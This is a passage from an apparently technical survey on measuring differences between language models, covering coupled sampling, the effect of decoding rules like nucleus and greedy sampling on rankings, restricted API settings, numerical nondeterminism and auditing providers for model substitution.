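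Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2025), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, derived the exact probability that the two tokens match:

Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the two models' probabilities for token i, and the outer sum covers only tokens that both models can produce. In the example, the tokens match 82% of the time, compared with 45% for independent draws. The maximum possible match rate is 88%, which is 1 minus the total variation distance (TV). Gumbel-max always reaches at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), or 78% here, and it reaches the maximum when there are only two tokens. Daliri and colleagues also tested it on next-token distributions from two Gemma models, with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters, and the match rate was often close to the maximum.

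In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) rely on a property of Gumbel-max called counterfactual stability. Suppose A gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4, and a set of random numbers leads it to output "yes". If B's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the same numbers must also lead B to output "yes", because B gives "yes" a higher probability than A does. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, samples with Gumbel-max by default, so coupling can be as simple as running both models with the same seed.

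A simpler sampler lays the tokens' probabilities end to end and uses a single random number to pick a point along the line. It has no such guarantee when there are three or more tokens, because a change in one token's probability moves the boundaries of all the tokens after it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect coupling to help with this sampler too, but by less.

### After the texts diverge

Coupling works best while both models are continuing the same text. If they agree on each token 99% of the time, two 200-token responses will be identical only 13% of the time. After the first mismatch, the models are continuing different texts, and their next-token distributions may have little in common. They still share the same random numbers at each position, but the likely next token may be a noun in one text and a comma in the other. A single extra word in one response is enough to misalign the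 two. Mismatches are common even when only the truncation rule differs, as in Khanbayov and Kurban's comparison of min-p and top-p.

Simulations of epidemics have a similar problem. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that two runs with the same seed use identical random numbers in the same order. But if an intervention changes who becomes infected, later events, such as recoveries and further infections, receive different numbers in the two runs. The paper solves this by tying each random number to an event instead of to a place in the sequence. This helps less with text, because once two responses have diverged, their events may no longer correspond.

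A shared opening can still make the final scores similar, for instance if the first few lines of a solution determine which method it uses. But the covariance is likely to shrink as the responses get longer and the models differ more.

### Maximal coupling

A coupling is maximal if it makes the two models' outputs identical as often as possible. Both models can give response y at the same time with a probability of at most min(P(y), Q(y)), and these minimums sum to 1 − TV. To reach that limit for whole responses:

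1. Draw a response y from A.
2. Use y as B's response too with probability Q(y)/P(y), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. If B does not keep y, draw new responses from B. Accept a response z with probability 1 − P(z)/Q(z), or never if P(z) is larger than Q(z). Use the first one accepted.

A and B both answered the earlier factual question correctly 70% of the time. When their samples are paired, B keeps all of A's right and wrong answers but never keeps "I don't know", which it can't produce. Step 3 always replaces it with a wrong answer, the only response that B gives more often than A does. The outputs match 80% of the time, and B is still wrong 30% of the time. Step 3 happens with probability TV and takes 1/TV draws on average, so the procedure takes an average of one extra draw per pair if the models differ at all.

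Coupling whole responses can produce many more matches than coupling each token. Suppose A chooses between two words with equal probability at each of 200 steps, while B's probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48. The best coupling of a single step gives the same word 98% of the time, but then all 200 words match only 1.8% of the time. The total variation distance between the complete texts is about 0.22, so a maximal coupling of whole texts makes them identical 78% of the time. Whole texts match more often because B is slightly more likely than A to choose some of the words in a text and slightly less likely to choose others, and these differences partly cancel.

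Exact agreement is still rare in long texts unless the models are nearly the same. Even for the two serving programs that Price and colleagues compared, a maximal coupling would make 500-token responses match only 41% of the time. For clearly different models, the distance is close to 1, so maximal coupling makes a new draw for nearly all of B's responses, while Gumbel-max at least preserves a common opening.

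Coupled samples also give an upper bound on the total variation distance, because that distance is the lowest mismatch rate any coupling can achieve. If 5% of coupled pairs differ, the distance is at most about 0.05, allowing for sampling error. A high mismatch rate does not show that the distance is large. Under token-by-token coupling, 98% of the pairs in the two-word example differ, although the distance is only 0.22. With Gumbel-max, however, two models with the same next-token probabilities always give the same text, so a single mismatch shows that the models' probabilities differ, unless small numerical errors caused it.

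### How many samples coupling saves

Corvelo Benz and colleagues proved that, compared with independent draws on the same prompts, coupled draws reduce the variance of X − Y by twice the average covariance between the two scores within a prompt, so this reduction is in addition to any from pairing by prompt. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the within-prompt covariance averages 0.14, and the variance falls by 0.28, from 0.37 to 0.09.

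They also proved that coupling must reduce the variance in two situations:

- There are two possible answers, each a single token, and both models give each of them some probability. The sampler has counterfactual stability.
- There are many possible single-token answers, one of which is correct. The sampler is Gumbel-max, and the two models' probabilities are close enough.

Neither proof covers long responses. When there are only two possible answers, an evaluator who can see the probabilities doesn't need to sample, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge. The proof for many answers also assumes that every token has a probability above zero, but nucleus sampling sets some probabilities to zero.

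They tested experimentally whether the savings extend further, beginning with MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. They told the models to reply with a single letter and asked each question ten times at temperature 0.7, with a different seed each time. On college computer science questions, they compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Coupled draws needed 40% fewer samples than independent ones to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 3.4 percentage points. For sufficiently similar models, the saving was as high as 75%. Results for Mistral and Qwen models followed the same pattern.

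On school mathematics problems and on programming tasks, where a response is a whole program, coupling saved samples only for some pairs of models. Similar models, such as Llama 8B and its 8-bit version, still had positively correlated scores, and comparing them took fewer samples with coupling. Other pairs had no positive correlation, and coupling did not change the number of samples needed. Coupling is therefore most useful for comparing a model with a quantized or lightly fine-tuned version of itself, where differences are also smallest and hardest to detect.

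### When coupling changes a ranking

Coupling doesn't change the difference in average scores, because it doesn't alter either model's output distribution. But it can change a win-rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common prompts. Each response is either good or bad, and two responses of the same quality tie, which counts as a win for neither.

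| Model | Success, prompt 1 | Success, prompt 2 | Average success | Win-rate, independent | Win-rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| M2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| M3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

With independent draws, a model with success rate s beats one with success rate t with probability s(1 − t). On prompt 1, M3 has success rate 0.5 and M1 has 0.4, so M3 beats M1 with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and M1 beats M3 with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. With coupled draws, M3 wins with probability 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 and M1 never wins. When win rates are averaged over both prompts and both opponents, M3 ranks first and M1 last with independent draws, but M1 ranks first with coupled draws.

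Corvelo Benz and colleagues take this to suggest that a model's apparent advantage in existing rankings may come from the randomness of generation. But the reversal depends on counting wins and ignoring losses. When every model gets a prompt right about half the time, independent draws produce many wins and almost as many losses. Subtracting losses from wins ranks the models in the order of their average success, with M1 at 0.0075, M3 at 0 and M2 at −0.0075, whether or not the draws are coupled.

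Coupled win-rates can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose M1 is always right on prompt 1 and never on prompt 2, while M2 and M3 are right 60% of the time on both. M1 has the lowest average success rate, 0.5 against 0.6, but the highest coupled win-rate, 0.20 against 0.15. Independent draws rank the models correctly here, with win-rates of 0.27 for M2 and M3 and 0.20 for M1.

The independent win-rate estimates how often a user who asks both models will prefer each answer, since services don't share random numbers. The coupled win-rate estimates how often changing the model changes the outcome when the random numbers stay the same. That may interest a developer, but the result depends on the coupling method as well as on the models. Wins minus losses, or the difference in average scores, is a better measure than either win-rate of which model gives better answers on average.

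Even wins minus losses can depend on the coupling if the judge's preferences are circular. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who prefers the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Two models each give the three responses equally often. One coupling pairs the responses so that model A always wins, and another so that model B always wins, although the models are identical. With independent draws, they would win equally often.

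Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that coupling the draws also changed the ranking of real models. They compared Llama 8B, three quantized versions of it and two smaller Llama models on 500 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o judged the responses and could declare a tie. With independent draws, the 8B model and its 8-bit version shared first place, with win-rates of 0.386 and 0.383, each with a margin of error of 0.002. With coupled draws, the rates were 0.367 and 0.356, and the 8B model alone came first. Ties between these two models rose by 24%.

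### Paying for fewer scores

If a person or a paid judge scores the responses, scoring may cost more than generating them. Coupling can reduce that cost, because two identical responses to the same prompt need only one score. *Fast A/B/n Testing* (Wen, 2026) uses this to compare many models at once.

With three or more models, it may be impossible to couple every pair maximally. Daliri and colleagues describe three distributions over three answers, each of which omits a different answer and gives the other two equal probability. The distance between any two is 0.5, so a maximal coupling would make each pair agree half the time, and the three agreement rates would sum to 1.5. But no answer is available to all three, so at most one pair can agree at a time, and the rates can sum to at most 1.

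Wen's method, Tree-Coupled A/B Testing, avoids the conflict by linking the models in a tree and maximally coupling only the linked pairs. Models joined by an unbroken chain of matches share one score. The expected number of scores per prompt is 1 plus the sum of the total variation distances along the links. Four models joined by three links, each with a distance of 0.1, would need 1.3 scores per prompt on average instead of 4. The tree can be a star with one baseline model at its centre, or it can link similar models to minimise the total distance.

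Wen tested the method on 12 models from RewardBench, where a model chooses the better of two responses, and on six combinations of model and prompt format from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice set. The method was about as precise as fully independent testing while using about 80% as many scores on RewardBench and 40% as many on MMLU-Pro. With equal budgets, the tree of similar models reduced the variance by about 67% on RewardBench and 31% on MMLU-Pro. Each model's choices were fixed in advance, so these savings came from sharing prompts and scores, not from coupling random text.

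Zhang and colleagues studied sampled text of up to 768 tokens. Their method, Contrast-Aware Feedback Acquisition (CAFA), determines which scores a comparison needs before obtaining any. If a base model and three updated versions all give the same response, storing scores for reuse reduces the number of scores needed from four to one. CAFA reduces it to zero, because the common score cancels out of every difference. It gives exactly the same estimates as scoring every response, and it works with any coupling. But if the evaluator also wants the base model's average score, nothing cancels and every distinct response needs a score.

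The table shows how much different couplings reduced the standard error relative to independent draws, for the same number of responses. The small updates were eight training steps at a very low learning rate. The last column covers up to 250 steps of reinforcement learning, which changed the model much more.

| Coupling | Qwen 1.5B, small updates | SmolLM2 1.7B, small updates | Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning |
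|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, token by token | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Maximal, whole responses | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.72–0.77 |

The number of samples needed grows with the square of the standard error, so a ratio of 0.32 means about a tenth of the samples would be enough. After reinforcement learning, maximal coupling still reduced the number of samples needed by 40% to 49%, and Gumbel-max by 23% to 32%.

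For the small updates, CAFA with maximal coupling removed 56% of the scores left after removing duplicates for Qwen and 90% for SmolLM2. After reinforcement learning, maximal coupling and CAFA together needed eight responses per prompt to reach a precision that required 16 with independent draws. This reduced the total work of generation and scoring by 46% to 51%. Zhang and colleagues chose the precision threshold after seeing the results, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

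The share of scores that CAFA avoided fell quickly as the models diverged. In one training run of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 85% after 2 steps, 56% after 8 and 4% after 32. All the runs used temperature 1 without truncation, so the share under nucleus sampling is unknown. Truncation could lower it, because a response can't be reused for B if it contains a token outside B's nucleus.

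### What coupling requires

Pairing by prompt needs only text, but coupling needs more access than most commercial services give. Gumbel-max requires control of the sampler or all the next-token probabilities. The top few are enough only if the decoding rule excludes every other token. Setting the same seed on two companies' services wouldn't work unless both turned random numbers into tokens in the same way. Maximal coupling of responses requires the probability of each whole response under both models. A service that hides its model's reasoning can't usefully provide this. Coupling is therefore mainly a tool for developers and for users of open-weight models.

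Token-by-token coupling also requires a shared vocabulary. Small differences are easy to handle. One version of Mistral 7B has 768 more tokens than earlier versions, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues gave the extra tokens a probability of zero in the earlier versions. For unrelated vocabularies, they suggest converting both models to produce one character at a time. The known methods use approximations, which could change how the models compare.

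Finally, the statistical analysis has to account for the pairing. Suppose 100 coupled pairs of responses give 70 right answers for A and 60 for B, and the only disagreements are ten pairs in which A alone is right. A standard test for two independent groups compares 70% with 60% and gives a p-value of about 0.14. A paired test uses only the ten disagreements. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour B as A, so the chance that all ten favour the same model is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. The permutation procedure should likewise swap the labels within each pair at random instead of shuffling all the responses together.

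Coupling can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. If every sampled pair for a prompt matches, the estimated variance for that prompt is zero, even though the models may sometimes differ on it. This happened for 30% to 49% of the prompts in some early SmolLM2 runs by Zhang and colleagues. A rare but serious difference could be missing from such a sample, and the standard error would not reflect it.

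## When does the decoding rule change the apparent difference?

The decoding rule changes each model's output distribution, whereas coupling only makes a difference between models easier to measure. The same decoding settings can affect A and B differently, so the two models may look more or less alike under nucleus sampling than under ancestral sampling, and sometimes their ranking reverses.

### Worked examples at p = 0.9

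Truncation can hide a difference completely. Suppose model A gives four tokens the probabilities 0.60, 0.32, 0.08 and 0, and model B gives them 0.60, 0.32, 0 and 0.08. The total variation distance between the models at this step is 0.08. The first two probabilities add up to 0.92, so nucleus sampling keeps only those two tokens for both models and rescales their probabilities to 0.652 and 0.348. The distance is then 0, so no number of samples under this rule could show that the models differ. If 20 steps of a response were like this and the models agreed everywhere else, the distance between whole responses would be 0.81 under ancestral sampling and still 0 under nucleus sampling.

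Truncation can also enlarge a difference. In the next example, the two models are much closer to begin with:

| Token | A | B | A at p = 0.9 | B at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.549 | 0.526 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.330 | 0.316 |
| Third | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.121 | 0.095 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Fifth | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Nucleus sampling keeps only A's three most likely tokens, whose probabilities add up to 0.91, enough to meet the threshold. B's top three add up to only 0.89, so B keeps a fourth token. This raises the total variation distance between the models from 0.02 to 0.063, and the entire 0.063 comes from the fourth token, which B can produce and A can't. Over 20 such steps, the distance between whole responses is at most 0.33 under ancestral sampling. Under nucleus sampling it is 0.73, because 73% of B's responses contain the fourth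 token at least once.

Applying the same nucleus sampling rule to models A and B can increase the total variation distance between them. Editing their finished responses in the same way, for instance by deleting every adjective, can never increase it. Nucleus sampling acts on each model's probabilities rather than its finished text, so it may cut the two models' token lists at different places. The increase can be large when the cumulative probability of the top tokens is close to p. Suppose p = 0.9, and A gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9005 and 0.0995 while B gives them 0.8995 and 0.1005. Nucleus sampling keeps only the first token for A but both for B, so the distance rises from 0.001 to 0.1005. For models that are almost identical, the distance created at one step can approach 1 − p.

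The decoding rule can change which model looks better. Suppose model A answers a question correctly 71% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and spreads the other 9% evenly over 90 nonsense tokens. Model B is right 73% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise. Under ancestral sampling, B leads by 2 points. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 removes A's nonsense tokens, so A is right 0.71/0.91 = 78% of the time. B stays at 73%, so A leads by 5 points. Under greedy decoding, both are always right.

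### Greedy decoding and rare behaviour

Greedy decoding is the extreme case of truncation, since it keeps one token at every step and gives it a probability of 1. The distance between two models at a single step is then either 0 or 1, whatever it was before. If A and B both give the same most likely token a probability of 0.02 and share no other token, the distance falls from 0.98 to 0. If A gives two tokens 0.51 and 0.49 while B gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the distance rises from 0.02 to 1. A greedy comparison therefore shows where the models' most likely tokens differ, but not how probable those tokens were or what else either model might have written.

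Nucleus sampling can keep more than the most likely token, but it can still hide rare behaviour. Suppose model A begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" 5% of the time and model B does so 0.1% of the time, and both otherwise begin with "Sorry". At p = 0.9, both always begin with "Sorry", so the comparison misses a fifty-fold difference that would matter to anyone whose users can turn truncation off.

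A rare response doesn't have to contain a rare token. If some behaviour requires ten tokens in a row that each have a probability of 0.5, it occurs about once in 1,000 responses, and nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 can't remove it. Truncation may even make it more common. If truncation keeps 0.92 of the probability at each of the ten steps, rescaling makes the behaviour 2.3 times as frequent. So results under nucleus sampling don't give an upper or a lower limit on how often a model misbehaves under ancestral sampling. An evaluator worried about rare behaviour has to sample under every rule users can choose, or at minimum under the least restrictive one.

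### Rankings that depended on the rule

The best-documented reversals come from older models. In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues generated web text with GPT-2 XL and used MAUVE to score how close it was to human writing. The scores were 0.02 with greedy decoding, 0.88 with ancestral sampling and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. Under nucleus sampling, the four sizes of GPT-2 scored between 0.88 and 0.94, so model size affected the score far less than the decoding rule did.

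The table shows the results for all four sizes. A higher human score means people preferred the text more often, and only the differences between human scores are meaningful.

| GPT-2 size | MAUVE, ancestral | MAUVE, nucleus | Human score, ancestral | Human score, nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.589 | 0.878 | −27.52 | −15.78 |
| Medium | 0.373 | 0.915 | −30.77 | −3.43 |
| Large | 0.845 | 0.936 | −6.93 | 12.55 |
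| XL | 0.882 | 0.940 | 8.97 | 15.66 |

People preferred the medium model to the small one under nucleus sampling, but their preference reversed under ancestral sampling. MAUVE scores reversed in the same way. Nucleus sampling used p = 0.9 for both models, so a difference in settings can't explain the reversals. The medium model probably had a worse tail of unlikely tokens, as in the invented example with nonsense answers. Perplexity measured with GPT-2 Large was 129 for the medium model's ancestral samples and 102 for the small model's, compared with 12.6 for human text. After truncation, the medium model's text had the lower perplexity, at 21 compared with 24 for the small model's.

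The reversal is less certain than it appears in the table. The human scores differ by only 3 points under ancestral sampling, compared with 12 under nucleus sampling. The MAUVE gap under ancestral sampling is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but it depends on the embedding. When Pillutla and colleagues replaced the GPT-2 embeddings with RoBERTa embeddings, the medium model scored higher under ancestral sampling too, by 0.292 to 0.174.

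Nucleus sampling doesn't always bring text closer to human writing. For a version of GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned on stories, MAUVE was 0.905 under ancestral sampling, 0.887 under nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and 0.920 at p = 0.95. An evaluator who tried only one of these values of p could have concluded that truncation helped or hurt, depending on the value.

Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, found a clearer reversal in a narrower property, the share of each text made up of stopwords (common words such as "that" and "so"). They trained several kinds of model on Wikipedia, drew a million texts from each under each decoding rule, and compared them with a million real articles. The table gives the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of this share in generated and real text, so a lower number means a closer match. LSTMs and convolutional networks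 are older designs than the transformer, which most current language models use.

| Model | Ancestral | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, vocabulary of word pieces | 0.023 | 0.062 |
| Transformer, vocabulary of whole words | 0.047 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional network | 0.036 | 0.102 |
| LSTM | 0.008 | 0.069 |

The whole-word transformer was the furthest from real text under ancestral sampling and the closest under nucleus sampling. This change is too large to be due to chance, which would seldom produce a gap above 0.002 with a million texts on each side. Truncation brought one model's use of common words closer to Wikipedia's and moved the other three further away. Nucleus sampling tended to help on other properties, such as how the number of different words grows with text length. Meister and Cotterell concluded that no combination of model and decoding rule matched human text in every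 respect.

### Accuracy on reasoning problems

For newer models, most of the evidence concerns accuracy, not closeness to human text. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. They varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 with top-p at 0.9, then varied top-p over the same range with the temperature at 0.8. A model's accuracy changed by up to 15 points across temperatures and up to 8 across top-p values. Higher temperatures tended to raise peak accuracy but make results less stable, while higher top-p values improved accuracy without reducing stability.

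Some of this variation is chance. One of the problem sets, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Changing only the random seed moved a model's score on this set by up to 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten seeds per setting on it. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, which is typical of their results, a ten-seed average has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The best and worst of 11 settings would then differ by about 5 points on average even if temperature had no effect. The 15-point swing between settings is too large for noise alone to explain, but noise could account for much of the 8-point swing.

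Published comparisons often mixed settings. In the evaluations that Hochlehnert and colleagues collected, developers had used temperatures between 0 and 0.7 and top-p values between 0.8 and 1, along with different software and numbers of runs. When the researchers retested the models under one procedure, several reported improvements disappeared. The developers of OpenRS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some test sets from further training. In the retest, three versions of OpenRS scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, not significantly different from the 28.7% scored by the model they started from. The retest changed more than the decoding settings, so those settings may not have caused the original gains.

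Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *QuantEval*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Their benchmark covers quantitative finance, including tasks that require a working trading strategy in code. They ran three commercial models at three temperatures, with top-p at 0.95. The table gives the percentage of coding tasks for which each model produced a working strategy:

| Temperature | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
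|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| 0.3 | 52.5 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 0.7 | 51.7 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

The order stayed the same, and accuracy on the other tasks moved by less than a point. This is weak evidence that rankings are generally stable, because the range of temperatures was narrow and the only gap in the table was large compared with the effect of temperature. The repeated runs are also suspiciously alike. In three runs at a temperature of 0.7, which should have been independent, the reasoning scores of all three models fell by exactly 0.5 points and then rose by exactly 0.9. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message according to which GPT-5 accepts only the default temperature of 1. If the same limit applied to Kang and colleagues, their three settings for GPT-5 all used the same temperature.

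Large differences between models may well persist when the temperature changes. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models to state how likely a given traveller was to choose each of 300 airports. Llama models of different sizes differed more from one another than a single model's answers differed between prompts, and the researchers report that their findings held under other temperatures and greedy decoding. This evidence is only indirect, because the models wrote their probabilities out as numbers. The decoding rule therefore affected how each model wrote its list, not how often it would have picked each airport.

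In La Rosa's experiments, a high temperature made some models far less accurate and hardly affected others. This suggests that a ranking is most likely to change when the models differ in their sensitivity to temperature. Two models that are equally accurate at a temperature of 0.7 could differ widely at 1.3 if only one of them is sensitive.

### Identical settings or each model's best?

Evaluators disagree about whether a fair comparison should use the same decoding settings for every model. Kang and colleagues gave all 13 models in their main results a temperature of 0 and a top-p of 0.95, though top-p has no effect at a temperature of 0. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature and top-p separately for each model and then using those values on every task.

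Using identical settings is most justified when an auditor wants to know whether two services run the same model. Gao and colleagues' test flagged two copies of one model as different almost every time when only the temperature was changed. If each service used its own settings, the auditor could not tell a difference in settings from a difference in weights.

The same setting can affect two models differently, so using identical settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose model B computes the same scores as model A, except that every score is twice as large. B at a temperature of 2 then has the same output distribution as A at a temperature of 1. If both run at 1, A might give three tokens the probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, while B gives them 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A user who always runs both models at 1 will notice the difference in behavior. But B can match A at any temperature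 by doubling its own, so neither model is more capable. Comparing each at its best temperature would correctly show a tie.

Choosing a model's best setting from noisy results inflates its score. If a model's true accuracy is the same at all 11 temperatures, and each measurement has a standard error of 1.6 points, as in the AIME example, the highest of the 11 measurements will be about 2.5 points above the true accuracy on average. A model tested at 11 settings would therefore appear better than an equally good model tested at one. The remedy is to try the same number of settings for each model, choose the best on one set of questions, and report the accuracy on another.

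Comparing models under identical settings shows whether their output distributions differ under a particular decoding rule, while tuning the settings for each model shows how well it can perform for someone willing to tune it. Many users aren't willing to do that, and the most relevant comparison for them may use the settings each developer recommends or applies by default. That comparison measures each model together with those settings, so readers can't attribute the result to the model alone.

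A sweep, which repeats the comparison over a range of settings, makes it unnecessary to rely on a single choice. The invented example in which A sometimes produces nonsense gives the following results:

| p | A correct (%) | B correct (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 0.72 | 78 | 100 | B, by 22 points |
| 0.90 | 78 | 73 | A, by 5 points |
| 0.95 | 75 | 73 | A, by 2 points |
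| 1.00 | 71 | 73 | B, by 2 points |

Together, the rows show that A is better only when p is between 0.73 and about 0.97, and no single row is the correct one. B's large lead at p = 0.72 comes from a narrow range in which B's right answer alone fills the nucleus and A's doesn't. An evaluator who saw only that row would think B far better. But when one model leads at every setting people are likely to use, the dispute about fairness doesn't affect the ranking.

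A sweep needs separate samples for every setting, and the evaluator has to correct for the number of tests. It is also best to choose the range before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who prefers A could report only the values of p at which A leads.

### Settings that users can't control

All of these designs require the evaluator to know which rule each model used, and current services often make that difficult. The AWS documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* says temperature must be 1.0 or unset and top-p must be 0.99 or unset. Users can't set both at once, and top-k is unavailable, so nobody can run this model at p = 0.9 through AWS. An evaluator who wants a common rule has to run the other model with settings that Claude Fable 5.1 allows.

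OpenAI's reasoning models generally have similar restrictions, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p settings when its reasoning is switched off, according to a user-made table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Switching off the reasoning also changes the responses, so a comparison at p = 0.9 would test a version of the model that many users never see.

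According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, requests to Claude Sonnet 5 that set the temperature, top-p or top-k still succeed, but the settings have no effect. A script that requested a temperature of 0.5 and top-p of 0.9 from two models would finish without an error and record the same settings for both, even if only one model had applied them.

Services for open models can have the same problem. Mei and colleagues sent 20 prompts to each of 36 endpoints at temperatures of 0 and 1 and compared the first 16 tokens of the responses. The temperature setting had no apparent effect at six endpoints. An evaluator can run this small check before any comparison that depends on the setting.

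Providers may also apply settings that the user never requested. Mei and colleagues found in earlier work that the endpoint run by one model's own developer applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared in the response. At a temperature of 1, this penalty makes such a token about 4.5 times less likely relative to tokens that haven't appeared. Anyone who ran the same weights without the penalty would find that the outputs differed from the endpoint's and might attribute the difference to the model. Hidden system prompts, which are instructions the provider adds before the user's message, can have a similar effect.

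### Software, hardware and rounding

Even a fully documented rule may not produce the same distribution on two computers. Price and colleagues' comparison of two serving programs showed how much the software can matter. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and averaged accuracy over several seeds. On AIME 2024, one model's accuracy still varied by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6.

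They also compared two evaluation programs that format prompts and extract answers differently. One model scored 26.6% with both. The second model scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other. The researchers describe such differences as generally 1 to 2 points, but this one is 4.5 points. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the gap could also be due to chance.

Rounding is one cause of such variation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In the double-precision arithmetic that most programming languages use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model adds up enormous numbers of terms, and the order can depend on the processor and on how many other requests it is handling. Two identical requests can therefore produce slightly different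 scores, an effect called numerical nondeterminism.

Tiny numerical errors can have large effects because decoding rules have sharp boundaries. An error can change which token greedy decoding picks when two are nearly tied, or which tokens nucleus sampling includes when their total probability is close to p. Suppose a model's two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. They should exactly fill the nucleus at p = 0.9, but their sum in double precision is 0.8999999999999999. A program that compares this sum with 0.9 would therefore include a third token, though a slightly different program might not.

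Setting a random seed can't prevent this, because the seed fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities. A better safeguard is to compare A with itself, with the same software, hardware and settings on both sides and the requests spread over the same period as in the comparison with B. If a second run of A on another cluster differs from the first as much as B does, the evaluator has no reason to attribute B's difference to the model.

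### Fitting the temperature before testing

When a provider won't reveal its settings, an auditor can try to estimate them. Mei and colleagues designed a method called API-TAIL to catch partial substitution, in which a provider sends some requests to a cheaper model. It fits a temperature to the responses, then looks for responses that are still surprising at that temperature. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights but no probabilities from the service, and sends each prompt only once.

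The method relies on a difference in pattern. A change of temperature makes all the responses a little more or less surprising to the advertised model. Partial substitution leaves most responses untouched and makes a few of them very surprising. The audit has four steps:

1. Run the advertised model over each response and record the surprisal (negative log probability) of every token at a temperature T. Subtract the average surprisal that the model's own samples would have at that position. Add up these differences over the response and divide by the standard deviation expected for the total. The result is a score z, which is usually close to 0 if the advertised model wrote the response at temperature T.
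2. Repeat this for every T from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and keep the T at which the z-scores of all the responses add up to almost 0.
3. At that temperature, count the responses with a z-score above 3.
4. Report a substitution if the count exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the model chooses each token of a 100-token response from the same three, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The model's own responses would contain these tokens about 60, 30 and 10 times. A response that contained them 50, 30 and 20 times would have a z-score of 3.2 and would count as surprising.

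The threshold has to allow for honest providers whose settings differ in other ways. Mei and colleagues generated responses from the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations that varied in temperature, top-p, penalties and numerical precision. For each configuration, they found the count that audits of an honest provider would exceed only 5% of the time. They used the largest of these counts as the threshold, which was between 5 and 8 responses out of 200.

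They tested the method on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The short responses had at most 30 tokens and a requested temperature of 0.5. The long ones had up to 400 tokens and used each provider's default settings. The table shows the power to detect one closely related substitute that answered 10% of 200 requests:

| Advertised model and response length | Temperature fitted | Temperature fixed at 1 |
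|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, long | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, short | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Gemma, long | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Without the fitting step, the threshold had to be high enough to allow for every legitimate temperature, and the test then detected nothing in three of the four cases. Fitting could have hidden the substitution by treating it as a higher temperature, but the substituted responses changed the estimated temperature only slightly, for example from 0.50 to 0.57 for short Qwen responses.

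Across all the substitutes the researchers tried, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 cases. On 26 ordinary endpoints that they treated as honest, the false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. The Hamming test and the rank-based test both had zero power against 10% substitution of short responses when they had to allow for the same range of legitimate settings. This is consistent with those tests' better earlier results, most of which involved a provider that had changed the model for every request and an auditor who knew the correct settings.

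The results also depended on which settings counted as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left penalties out of those settings, the method wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. An endpoint that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones, although nobody had shown that it used another model. With long responses, the method almost never detected one substitute, the previous version of Qwen as served by its developer, even when that version answered a quarter of the requests.

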